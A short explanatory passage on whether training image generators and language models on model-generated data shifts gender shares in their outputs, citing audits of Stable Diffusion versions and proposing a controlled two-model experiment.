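None of the retraining studies described here traces a change in a released image generator to generated pictures in its training data. Audits of successive versions can't settle the question either. Men's share rose and then fell across the versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, which doesn't look like a steady drift. But the versions also differed in design and training data, and those differences could hide a feedback effect. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two generators that differ only in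 whether their training data includes generated pictures, then give both the same occupation prompts.

Developers already deliberately train some language models, such as the reasoning version of OLMo 3, on text from other models. If those other models favour women in professional jobs, as many language models do, this training could increase the surplus of women in generated text while the share of men in generated pictures grows.
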